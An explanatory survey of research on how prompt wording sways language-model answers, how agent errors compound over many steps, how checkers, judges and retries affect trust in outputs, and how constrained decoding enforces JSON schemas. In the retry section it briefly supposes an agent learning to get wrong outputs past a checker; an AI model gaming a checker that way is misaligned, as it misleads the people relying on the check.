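The order of two names should not change the answer to a question such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models many such questions in both orders. Order had a stronger effect than the fame of the names or the words usually associated with them. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item came in the position the model favored.

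The models often had the information they needed. When Lehmann and colleagues asked for the two numbers separately, comparing those numbers gave the right answer more often than asking the models for a direct comparison. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their comparisons were more consistent with their own numbers.

Wording may also affect whether a model reasons at all. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares asking 29 models for a bare answer on GSM8K with forcing them to give one. Accuracy was on average 6.8 to 17.8 points higher when the prompt only asked, depending on which of four wordings it used. A model that is only asked can still work through the problem first, and some wordings probably discourage this more than others.

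GSM-Symbolic, a well-known 2024 study of school mathematics problems, found that logically irrelevant clauses can cause large changes in performance, as cited by Faghih and colleagues. For example, a problem about the price of six apples might mention that two of them are green.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) included irrelevant text in a much larger test. A model rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times, using five methods. One added unrelated background, such as historical trivia, and another added typing errors. The commercial model Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 original and rewritten prompts, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 100.

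Instructions with higher average scores varied less in score across their versions. Each extra point of standard deviation went with a mean about 1.1 points lower, and this relationship explained 70% of the variation in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but it is partly arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 95 and one scores 20, the low score reduces the mean from 95 to 88 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 22.

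The relationship also covers all five methods together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant text. One method was to make the instructions vaguer, and a good model may well answer a vaguer request differently.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers grade answers. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options and count the most probable one as its choice, instead of letting it write an answer. If a model would normally begin with "The correct answer is", the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first token may be a poor guide to which option it would choose. Changing the prompt's format can then change the score even if the written answer would stay the same.

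One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks and graded the results in two ways. With probability scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model compared Gemma 2's written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points.

The ranking of models also became more stable. The average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open-weight models. On mathematics problems, ordinary software that recognizes equivalent expressions gave almost the same stability, so a judge model isn't always necessary.

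These results are strong evidence against taking large swings in benchmark averages at face value, but they don't show that individual answers are stable. Human annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, though Hua and colleagues consider this agreement high. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Faghih and colleagues, who also graded written answers instead of option probabilities, found the same combination of stable averages and changing answers.

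The wording of a judge model's prompt can also change its verdicts. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines 50 judging prompts to see whether six features of wording make different judges agree more often. None of the six features did so consistently.

### Choices and opinions

Some prompts have no correct answer, so a test can only compare models' answers to different wordings. The Political Compass is a questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people on economic and social scales from −10 to 10. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrasing the English version changed the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A single score therefore describes a model's answers to one version of the questionnaire.

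Agents can react even more strongly to changes in wording. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents that received no specific task in simulated public services. In the education scenario, a Qwen model said it needed an instruction in six of ten runs. With one rewording of the prompt it never said this, and with another it said it in all ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference as large as 0 versus 10 would almost never occur by chance.

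Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, found that rewording prompts had no reliable effect on models' answers. They asked models whether they would first deal with a person or animal at little risk or an object about to be damaged. In one scenario, a healthy Labrador stands in five centimetres of water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. A language model paraphrased 285 such prompts, and two other models approved 262 of the paraphrases. Each tested model answered every version four times. The table shows how often each model chose the person or animal.

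| Model | Original | Paraphrase | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

These models are newer than the ones Faghih and colleagues tested. Every interval includes zero, but Jev's also includes a drop of more than 20 points, so the data can't rule out a large effect on that model.

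The test also compares overall rates, which would stay the same if the paraphrases changed individual choices equally often in both directions. Such changes would be hard to detect here because the answers vary even when the wording stays the same. On the full set of original prompts, DeepSeek's four answers to the same prompt included a contradiction about 35% of the time.

### Training models to ignore wording

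Developers can try to reduce prompt sensitivity during instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with good responses. The simplest method is to include several wordings of each instruction. Other methods add a penalty to the loss when the model's outputs or internal representations differ between wordings.

Sadrieh first measured how much a better choice of template could help. Suppose template A works on one question and fails on another, while template B does the reverse. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, so neither is better overall, but every answer depends on the template. Sadrieh's measure of this is

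interaction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst template's average scores) / (average gap between the best and worst score on a single question)

In the example, the first gap is 0 and the second is 1, so the interaction is 1. If the same template were always best and the same one always worst, the interaction would be 0. Across four models and 11 test datasets, it averaged 0.54. Comparing template averages would therefore miss more than half of the sensitivity, and choosing the best template for a dataset can't remove this part.

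Sadrieh then looked at how different wordings affect the model during training. For each training example, the software computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how changing each of the model's parameters would affect the loss. Ordinary training averages the gradients from all wordings. Sadrieh found that the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and that averaging reduced the gradients' magnitude by about a fifth.

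Prompt-TIES, one of two methods that Sadrieh developed, combines the gradients differently:

1. For each wording, it sets the smallest 20% of the gradient's values to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values from all wordings and notes whether the sum is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the values that have the same sign as the sum.

Suppose four wordings give a parameter the values 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.05. The ordinary average is about 0.16. If the first step removes the 0.05, the remaining values have a positive sum, so Prompt-TIES leaves out the −0.2 and averages 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.4. Prompt-DARE, the second method, removes a random 20% of the values instead of the smallest ones and scales up the rest to compensate.

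Sadrieh trained models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of tasks. The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of a question's score across templates. If a model fails a question under every template, the variance is zero, so Sadrieh counted only questions the model solved with at least one.

The two new methods nearly halved this variance in the models whose parameters were all trainable, with little loss of accuracy. Mixing several wordings into the training data gave the highest accuracy. The methods with extra penalties also raised accuracy but didn't reliably reduce the variance.

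The fully trained models had only about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. For the two models with 8 billion parameters, Sadrieh trained a small set of added weights, and the claim of nearly halved variance doesn't apply to those two models.

Sadrieh's main score may also exaggerate the improvement. It measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses points. Sadrieh chose this score because users receive generated text, not a ranking of options. But a model could lower its variance under this score by phrasing its answers more uniformly, without the answers becoming more consistent in meaning.

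## Errors over many steps and what a checker can repair

An agent that repairs a program may make a hundred tool calls, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step is right with probability q, whatever happens at the other steps, the chance that all n steps are right is

P(all n steps right) = qⁿ

With q = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 0.37. The table gives the chance of a run without mistakes for other values.

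| Chance that a step is right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The 37% appears twice because the chance of finishing without a mistake depends almost entirely on the expected number of mistakes, n × (1 − q), which is 1 in both cases. To get through 100 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, an agent must average no more than about one mistake per 950 steps.

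### Recovery and clustering

The formula treats every mistake as final, but agents repair many of theirs. Hydari and Iqbal's example is a data-analysis agent that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the chance of a good result becomes

(1 − (1 − q)(1 − r))ⁿ

If each step is correct with probability q = 0.99 and a fraction r = 0.9 of mistakes are repaired, a 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 37% without repair. Repairing nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect as making one-tenth as many. The agent can only repair mistakes that it can detect and undo, which rules out most payments to the wrong account.

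Undetected mistakes can make later steps worse. In Hydari and Iqbal's model of an agent, each step starts from a state that includes the conversation so far and any files or databases the agent can reach. An undetected wrong entry in a file remains part of that state at every later step, so the errors are not independent.

Errors also cluster by task. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate per step is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks: all of the easy half and 13% of the hard half. For a given average error rate, differences between tasks always raise the average success rate above qⁿ, but a user whose tasks are all hard still gets a 13% success rate.

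### Time horizons

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how success declines as tasks get longer. Its main measure, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled human would need, and most agents are several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

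1. Professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times counts as its length.
2. The agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates task length to the probability of success.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If unrepaired mistakes occurred at a constant rate, a 27-hour horizon would mean an average of one per 39 hours of human work. Agents that made a fatal mistake in 1% of their steps and never recovered could not reach a horizon close to 27 hours.

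A 50% horizon is a poor guide to the tasks a model completes 99% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR figures that put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve in the logarithm of task length has two parameters, so these two figures are enough to calculate where it crosses 99%. The last column shows what a constant rate of unrepaired mistakes would imply instead.

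| Success rate | Length on the logistic curve | Length at a constant mistake rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 minutes |

Two curves with the same 50% horizon give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of four, though both are a tiny fraction of the 50% horizon and neither was measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% horizon.

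An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may not succeed half the time on each task. METR reports that, over six runs of each task lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, the probability of three successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is about 38%, compared with 12.5% if every task were a coin flip. "Always" is slightly too strong, though, since an agent with a 90% success rate on a task would pass all six runs about half the time. Someone who wants an agent to do the same job every day should test it on that job, because they can't tell from the horizon which third the job belongs to.

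The horizons are less certain than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A small change in success rates can therefore greatly change an 80% horizon such as GPT-5's, which is 25 minutes.

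METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and software can grade them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents inside OpenAI complete, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff delegate to them. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours for that work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap could come from delegated tasks that nobody could complete, and some from Naam's benchmark figures, which he converted from a general index of capability. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to ordinary office work.

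### The same agents, ten times over

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) has the most thorough measurements of how much an agent's results vary. The study used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where automated tests check whether a fix works. It combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. Each of these six agents attempted every problem ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature its developers recommend, for 60,000 runs in total.

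To estimate pass@k and pass^k from m runs per task, of which cᵢ succeed on task i, they used

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose six of ten runs succeed. There are 120 ways to choose three runs, of which 20 contain only successes and four contain only failures, so pass^3 is 0.17 and pass@3 is 0.97. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.6 would give 0.22 for pass^3. That shortcut is too high on average, because lucky samples raise the cube by more than unlucky ones lower it.

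The table shows results, in percent, for two of the agents at their recommended temperatures. The last row is a calculation for an imaginary agent with the same chance of success on every task.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |
| Imaginary agent, 34.4% on every task | 34.4 | 87.9 | 0.5 |

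Five attempts help DeepSWE much less than they would help the imaginary agent, and DeepSWE is much more consistent. This is the clustering described above, in which the agent nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others.

When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark, the highest and lowest scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This is no more than luck would produce, since the score of an agent with a 34% chance of solving each of 500 problems would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the observed standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. But many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run of each system. At the median level of variation, detecting a true difference of two points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes about 36.

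Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation in any of the six agents. It lowered DeepSWE's success rate with nano-agent from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 did equally well at both of its temperature settings. The scaffold had a larger effect on Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the problems with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym.

Runs of the same agent diverged early. For DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median first difference came at the fifth token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a problem in the web framework Django began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and later inserted its new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

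Bjarnason and colleagues infer that longer runs will vary more. That is plausible, but they didn't compare tasks of different lengths, and an early difference between runs isn't necessarily harmful.

### What an accepted output is worth

Suppose a fraction p of an agent's outputs is right, and a checker accepts right outputs at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Of all outputs, a share pa is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted output is right is therefore

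P(right | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A checker's usefulness depends on how often the agent is right. A checker with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05 accepts 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If 300 of an agent's 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts on average 285 of those and 35 of the 700 wrong ones. The checker is useful here, because 89% of what it accepts is right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are right, it accepts on average 9.5 of those and 49.5 of the 990 wrong ones, so it is nearly useless, because only 16% of what it accepts is right.

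Acceptance by the checker multiplies the odds that an output is right by a/b, which is 19 here. Raising the odds from 1:99 to 99:1 takes a factor of 9,801, so with a = 0.95 the checker could accept only about one in ten thousand wrong outputs. A sound checker has b = 0, so any output it accepts is right, however rare right outputs are.

False rejects affect this figure less, since halving a only halves the odds, but they can still be common. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a widely used grader for school mathematics that looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number, and so marks many correct answers wrong because they are phrased differently.

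Correct outputs become even rarer near the limit of what a model can do. *NOVA* (2026) analyzes AI systems that search for new knowledge and build on the results they have accepted. As valid new results become rarer, most of the results such a system adds to its store can be invalid, even if it wrongly accepts only a small, constant fraction of the invalid results it checks.

### Trying again until something passes

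An obvious remedy is to keep sampling until the checker accepts. On each attempt, the agent produces an accepted right output with probability pa, an accepted wrong one with probability (1 − p)b, and a rejected one with the remaining probability R. The accepted right output may come on the first attempt, or after one rejection, or after two, and so on:

pa + R·pa + R²·pa + … = pa / (1 − R) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

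This is the same expression as before. Retrying changes how often the user gets an output, but not how far an accepted output can be trusted. For p = 0.01 and the checker above, the possible results are:

| | One attempt | Retry until accepted |
|---|---|---|
| User gets a right output | 1% | 16% |
| User gets a wrong output | 5% | 84% |
| User gets nothing | 94% | 0% |

It takes 17 attempts on average to get there. Whether the right-hand column is an improvement depends on what a wrong output costs.

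Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this problem in 2024 with programs that had to pass unit tests, which can be too weak to catch every bug. As *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarizes their findings, false accepts limit the accuracy resampling can reach, and the best number of attempts is often small. They also found that a model's accuracy on a single attempt is strongly correlated with its false-accept rate, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* replicates that correlation on three programming benchmarks. If a weak model's accepted programs are right 89% of the time, more attempts can't bring it up to the level of a strong model that is right 95% of the time on its first attempt.

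The best number of attempts is small because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with the same checker. Of the outputs accepted on the first attempt, 87% are right. By the tenth attempt, nearly all the easy tasks are finished, and only 18% of newly accepted outputs are right. If a wrong output does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after four attempts.

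All this assumes that false accepts occur at a fixed rate. If the agent learns why the checker rejected its earlier attempts, it may get better at the task, which raises p, or at getting wrong outputs accepted, which raises b.

### Checking every step

For long runs, the timing of the check can matter as much as its quality. Suppose again that an agent takes 100 independent steps, all of which have to be right. The table compares no check, one check of the finished run, and a check after every step. Both kinds of check have a = 0.95 and b = 0.05. If a run or step fails its check, the agent repeats it.

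| Chance that a step is right | No check | Check at the end | Check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 10% | 76% |

When steps are error-prone, a correct run is so rare that most runs that pass the final check are wrong. A single step is right 95% of the time before checking, and a check that multiplies the odds of being right by 19 raises this to 99.7%.

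Checking each step also saves work. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and the checker is perfect. Repeating the whole run until every step is right takes about 170 runs on average, or 17,000 steps, while repeating only the failed steps takes about 105 steps in total. But many steps can't be judged on their own. Whether it is a good idea to open a particular file first may depend on what the agent finds later. Some steps also can't be undone and retried, such as sending an email.

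### Self-review, second models and external tools

A second checker of the kind above multiplies the odds by the same factor again only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With p = 0.01, adding an independent second checker raises the share of accepted outputs that are right from 16% to 78%. If the second checker accepts half of the wrong outputs that got past the first, the share rises only to 27%, and if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share stays at 16%.

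A model can catch errors in its own output. In the ProofGrid tests, models rejected their own invalid steps, but only after a conventional checker had singled those steps out. Without that help, a model has to find the errors itself, and if false information in the model caused a mistake, it will probably affect the review too.

Even a review that catches many mistakes can lower accuracy. Suppose it turns 30% of wrong answers into right ones and 5% of right answers into wrong ones. A model that was right half the time improves to 62.5%, but one that was right 90% of the time drops to 88.5%, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

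A different model may catch errors that the first one misses, though models trained on much the same text share some blind spots. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes research in economic theory where one AI system proposes results and another, OpenAI's Codex, tries to refute them. Codex raised false alarms, such as demands for unnecessary generality, which a human had to sort out. Missed errors are more dangerous, because a flawed lemma passes if both systems accept it, and a claim that survives several attempts at refutation may still be wrong. Some of the numerical checks also gave limited assurance, because they ran with a single random seed.

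When checking finished proofs in ProofGrid, GPT-5.2 accepted 88% of correct proofs and 9% of faulty ones (a = 0.88, b = 0.09), so its acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about ten. With the test's mix of mostly correct proofs, about 98% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. If only one proof in ten were correct, the figure would be 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted none of the 53 faulty proofs, but a judge that accepts 5% of faulty proofs on average would also accept none of 53 about 7% of the time.

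More computation improves a judge up to a point. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses a proposer to look for possible errors in a solution and a validator to vote 16 times on each possible error. As the proposer examined smaller parts of the solutions, the method caught more wrong solutions at a given rate of false rejections, but the gains eventually leveled off. Extra votes don't remove that limit, just as extra passes in ARES don't correct the entailment model's errors.

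An external tool such as a compiler or proof checker applies fixed rules, so the model's misconceptions do not bias its verdict. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati uses the name LLM-Modulo for systems that combine a language model with such tools. The model generates a candidate, the tool tests it, and the model tries again if the tool rejects it. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of Google's AlphaProof, which wrote proofs for Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean and kept generating new attempts until Lean's checker accepted one.

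In such a system, any guarantee comes from the tool. The model determines how long the search takes. If one candidate in a hundred is correct and the tool makes no mistakes, the loop needs 100 attempts on average. If the model can't produce a correct candidate, the loop never ends. Kambhampati expects similar systems to be useful for planning and for writing programs. But their tools have to be adapted to each application, and the approach doesn't suit chatbots, whose answers mostly have no formal standard to meet.

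### Where no exact check exists

This last limitation is the best argument for learned judges. No tool can decide whether a summary is fair or a reply to a customer is helpful, so the realistic options are a model judge, a person or no check at all. If 80% of an agent's replies are good, a judge that multiplies the odds that an accepted reply is good by ten raises the share of good replies among those accepted to about 98%. Model judges can also be better than crude exact checks, because a judge that understands an answer won't reject it for lacking the words "The answer is".

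Judges do less well where good outputs are rare or quality is hard to define. With more attempts, models produce at least one right answer to more and more problems, but learned scoring models stop getting better at picking out that answer long before the number of solved problems stops growing, according to earlier work that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites. On tasks that call for judgment in METR's November tests, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and they designed no evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

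A judge that gives scores instead of verdicts lets its user choose how strict to be. Suppose a higher passing score reduces a, the chance of accepting a right output, from 0.95 to 0.5, and b, the chance of accepting a wrong one, from 0.05 to 0.005. If 1% of outputs are right (p = 0.01), the share of accepted outputs that are right rises from 16% to 50%, while the average number of attempts per accepted output rises from 17 to 100. To choose a passing score well, the user needs to know a and b for the outputs the judge will score. This requires people to grade a sample of those outputs, including some that the judge accepted.

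## Schemas and constrained decoding

When an agent calls a tool, the program that receives the call needs its parts in a fixed form. A schema describes that form, usually for JSON, a common text format for data. Here is an invented schema for a refund tool:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "tool": {"const": "issue_refund"},
    "account": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{8}$"},
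    "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["tool", "account", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A valid call has exactly these three fields. The account must be a string of eight digits, and the amount can't be negative. This call is valid:

```
{"tool": "issue_refund", "account": "48213077", "amount": 40}
```

Engineers can enforce a schema in two ways. One is to let the model write the call freely, then check it with a program called a validator. If the call is invalid, the model tries again, often with the validator's error message added to its prompt. The other way is constrained decoding, which stops the decoder from choosing any token that would make the call invalid.

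The code around the model affects how often structured output is valid. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested six Python implementations that connected one model to the same schemas, with 5,400 trials on business tasks such as reading invoices. All six used structured output and had the same nominal retry limit. Three produced valid output almost every time, but only 68% of outputs across all six were valid.

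### Constrained decoding step by step

1. Before generation, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid text. In the conversion that *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes, an object becomes a chain of rules with one link per field, a list becomes a rule that can repeat, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives.
2. During generation, a parser keeps track of where the text so far stands in the grammar, including which objects are still open.
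3. The software works out which tokens in the vocabulary can still lead to a valid text. This can depend on more than the last few characters. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, give the example of a token that consists of two closing braces. It closes an inner object and the object around it, so it is allowed only if neither lacks a required field.
4. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1.
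5. It samples a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 2.

Suppose the text has reached `"amount": ` and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to "40", 0.1 to "4" and 0.1 to "forty". The schema requires a number, so the mask removes "forty" and the quotation mark, which would start a string. After rescaling, "40" has a probability of 0.75 and "4" has 0.25.

This extra work doesn't have to slow generation down. Where the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field, the software can write it without running the model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on tool calls in which Guidance, a constrained-decoding program that does this, took 6 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 for the same model without constraints. Outlines, another such program, took 30.

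If the software enforces the whole schema and generation finishes, the output will always match it. But a token limit can stop generation in the middle of an object.

### Valid calls with wrong contents

Suppose the customer's account number is 48213077 and the model writes 48213707 in a refund call. The call is still valid because the schema only requires eight digits, so the refund goes to a stranger. A schema can also cause such an error when the customer never gave an account number, because constrained decoding makes the model fill in eight digits unless the schema allows an empty value.

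*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared how often 21 models followed a schema with how often they filled it in correctly when extracting facts from texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99% of its answers and filled in 80% of the values correctly, but only 47% of its answers were right in every field. In one error, a model listed a musician's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist".

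The scoring was strict, counting "United States" instead of "American" as wrong, along with the right items in a different order. Some of the wrong values would therefore be harmless in practice, but no schema check can distinguish them from the harmful ones. The models also had their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

### How much of a schema the software enforces

JSON Schema has many features, and software may support only some of them. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding engines on thousands of real schemas. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted, and called the share of those that led to valid output the compliance rate. The table gives percentages for 1,707 tool-call schemas and 1,240 hard schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

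| Engine | Tool calls: accepted | Valid output | Compliance | Hard: accepted | Valid output | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 98 | 60 | 41 | 69 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 97 | 61 | 39 | 63 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 93 | 69 | 28 | 41 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 96 | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 100 |

OpenAI's engine rejected most of the hard schemas, but its output complied with those it accepted. Google's Gemini, the sixth engine, took the same conservative approach and accepted fewer than 1% of the hard schemas. The open-source engines accepted far more but often failed to produce compliant output. Some of these failures were timeouts, which explain most of the low figures for Outlines, and others were false accepts. XGrammar had false accepts in 38 of the 45 feature categories in the official JSON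 Schema test suite, and Guidance had them in one.

An engine can also be too strict. JSON fields may come in any order, but a grammar that allows every order can become enormous because it has to track which fields the text already contains. With 20 required fields, there are about a million possible combinations. Some decoders therefore require a fixed order. Cao and colleagues instead record the fields as the text is generated. They worked with diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once rather than going from left to right. On a benchmark of tool calls, one such model, DiffusionGemma, got 37% right with a fixed order and 82% when any order was allowed.

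The table covers engine versions from early 2025, and the engines have developed since. The results come from a single greedy answer per schema, mostly from a model with 1 billion parameters, though OpenAI's engine ran with a different model. Engineers who rely on constrained decoding still have a reason to validate the output, because validation takes almost no compute and catches an engine's false accepts.

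### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking checks whether a token *can* lead to a valid text but not how likely the model is to write one from there. Suppose a model gives its first token A a probability of 0.9 and its first token B a probability of 0.1. If the model then continued freely, it would produce a valid text 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Among valid texts, the share that start with A is

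P(A | valid) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

Token masking picks A with a probability of 0.9, because both tokens can lead to valid text and so the mask removes neither. After A, later masks force the text into one of the few valid continuations, to which the model gave a very low probability.

Validating and retrying avoids this distortion if every attempt uses the same prompt. The first valid text then starts with A 9% of the time, as it should, and takes about ten attempts on average. With a long text and a restrictive grammar, retrying can take too many attempts to be practical.

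Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to get the right probabilities without the wait. For any partial text, they define its expected future grammaticality, c, as the probability that the model would complete it validly if it continued freely. The correct probability of a next token is then proportional to

p(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1. Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is infeasible, so Park and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called ASAp:

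1. Start with c = 1 for every partial text that can still become valid, which is ordinary masking.
2. Generate a text, and note how much probability the mask removed at each step.
3. Go back through the text from its end and lower the estimates of c accordingly.
4. Generate the next text with the new estimates.

Suppose the first text starts with A and shows that at least 95% of the probability after A leads to invalid text. The estimate for A drops to 0.05 while the one for B stays at 1, so the probability that the next text starts with A is 0.045 / 0.145, or 31%. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values and never fall below them.

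Masking went badly wrong in one test. A model was prompted for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. The grammar allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because any string that started with 0 had to continue as 00000. ASAp soon corrected this. Its results on realistic programming tasks were mixed. On one task, 1,588 of 2,000 programs from ASAp were correct, compared with 12 from masking, but on another, ASAp produced 69 correct programs and masking produced 363. In some cases, ASAp's estimates had hardly improved after 2,000 samples.

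ASAp is slow because it must encounter each kind of error before it can adjust for it, as *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two later methods that try to reach the same target faster. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial texts in parallel and periodically resamples them, while Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a complete valid text and repeatedly rewrites its ending.

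In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to predict c from the parser's current state and the candidate token. The model learns from 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar, each labelled valid or invalid. On average, its output was four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking's, by a standard measure of divergence, and it took at most 25% longer. ASAp was up to 20 times slower than masking and was further from the target.

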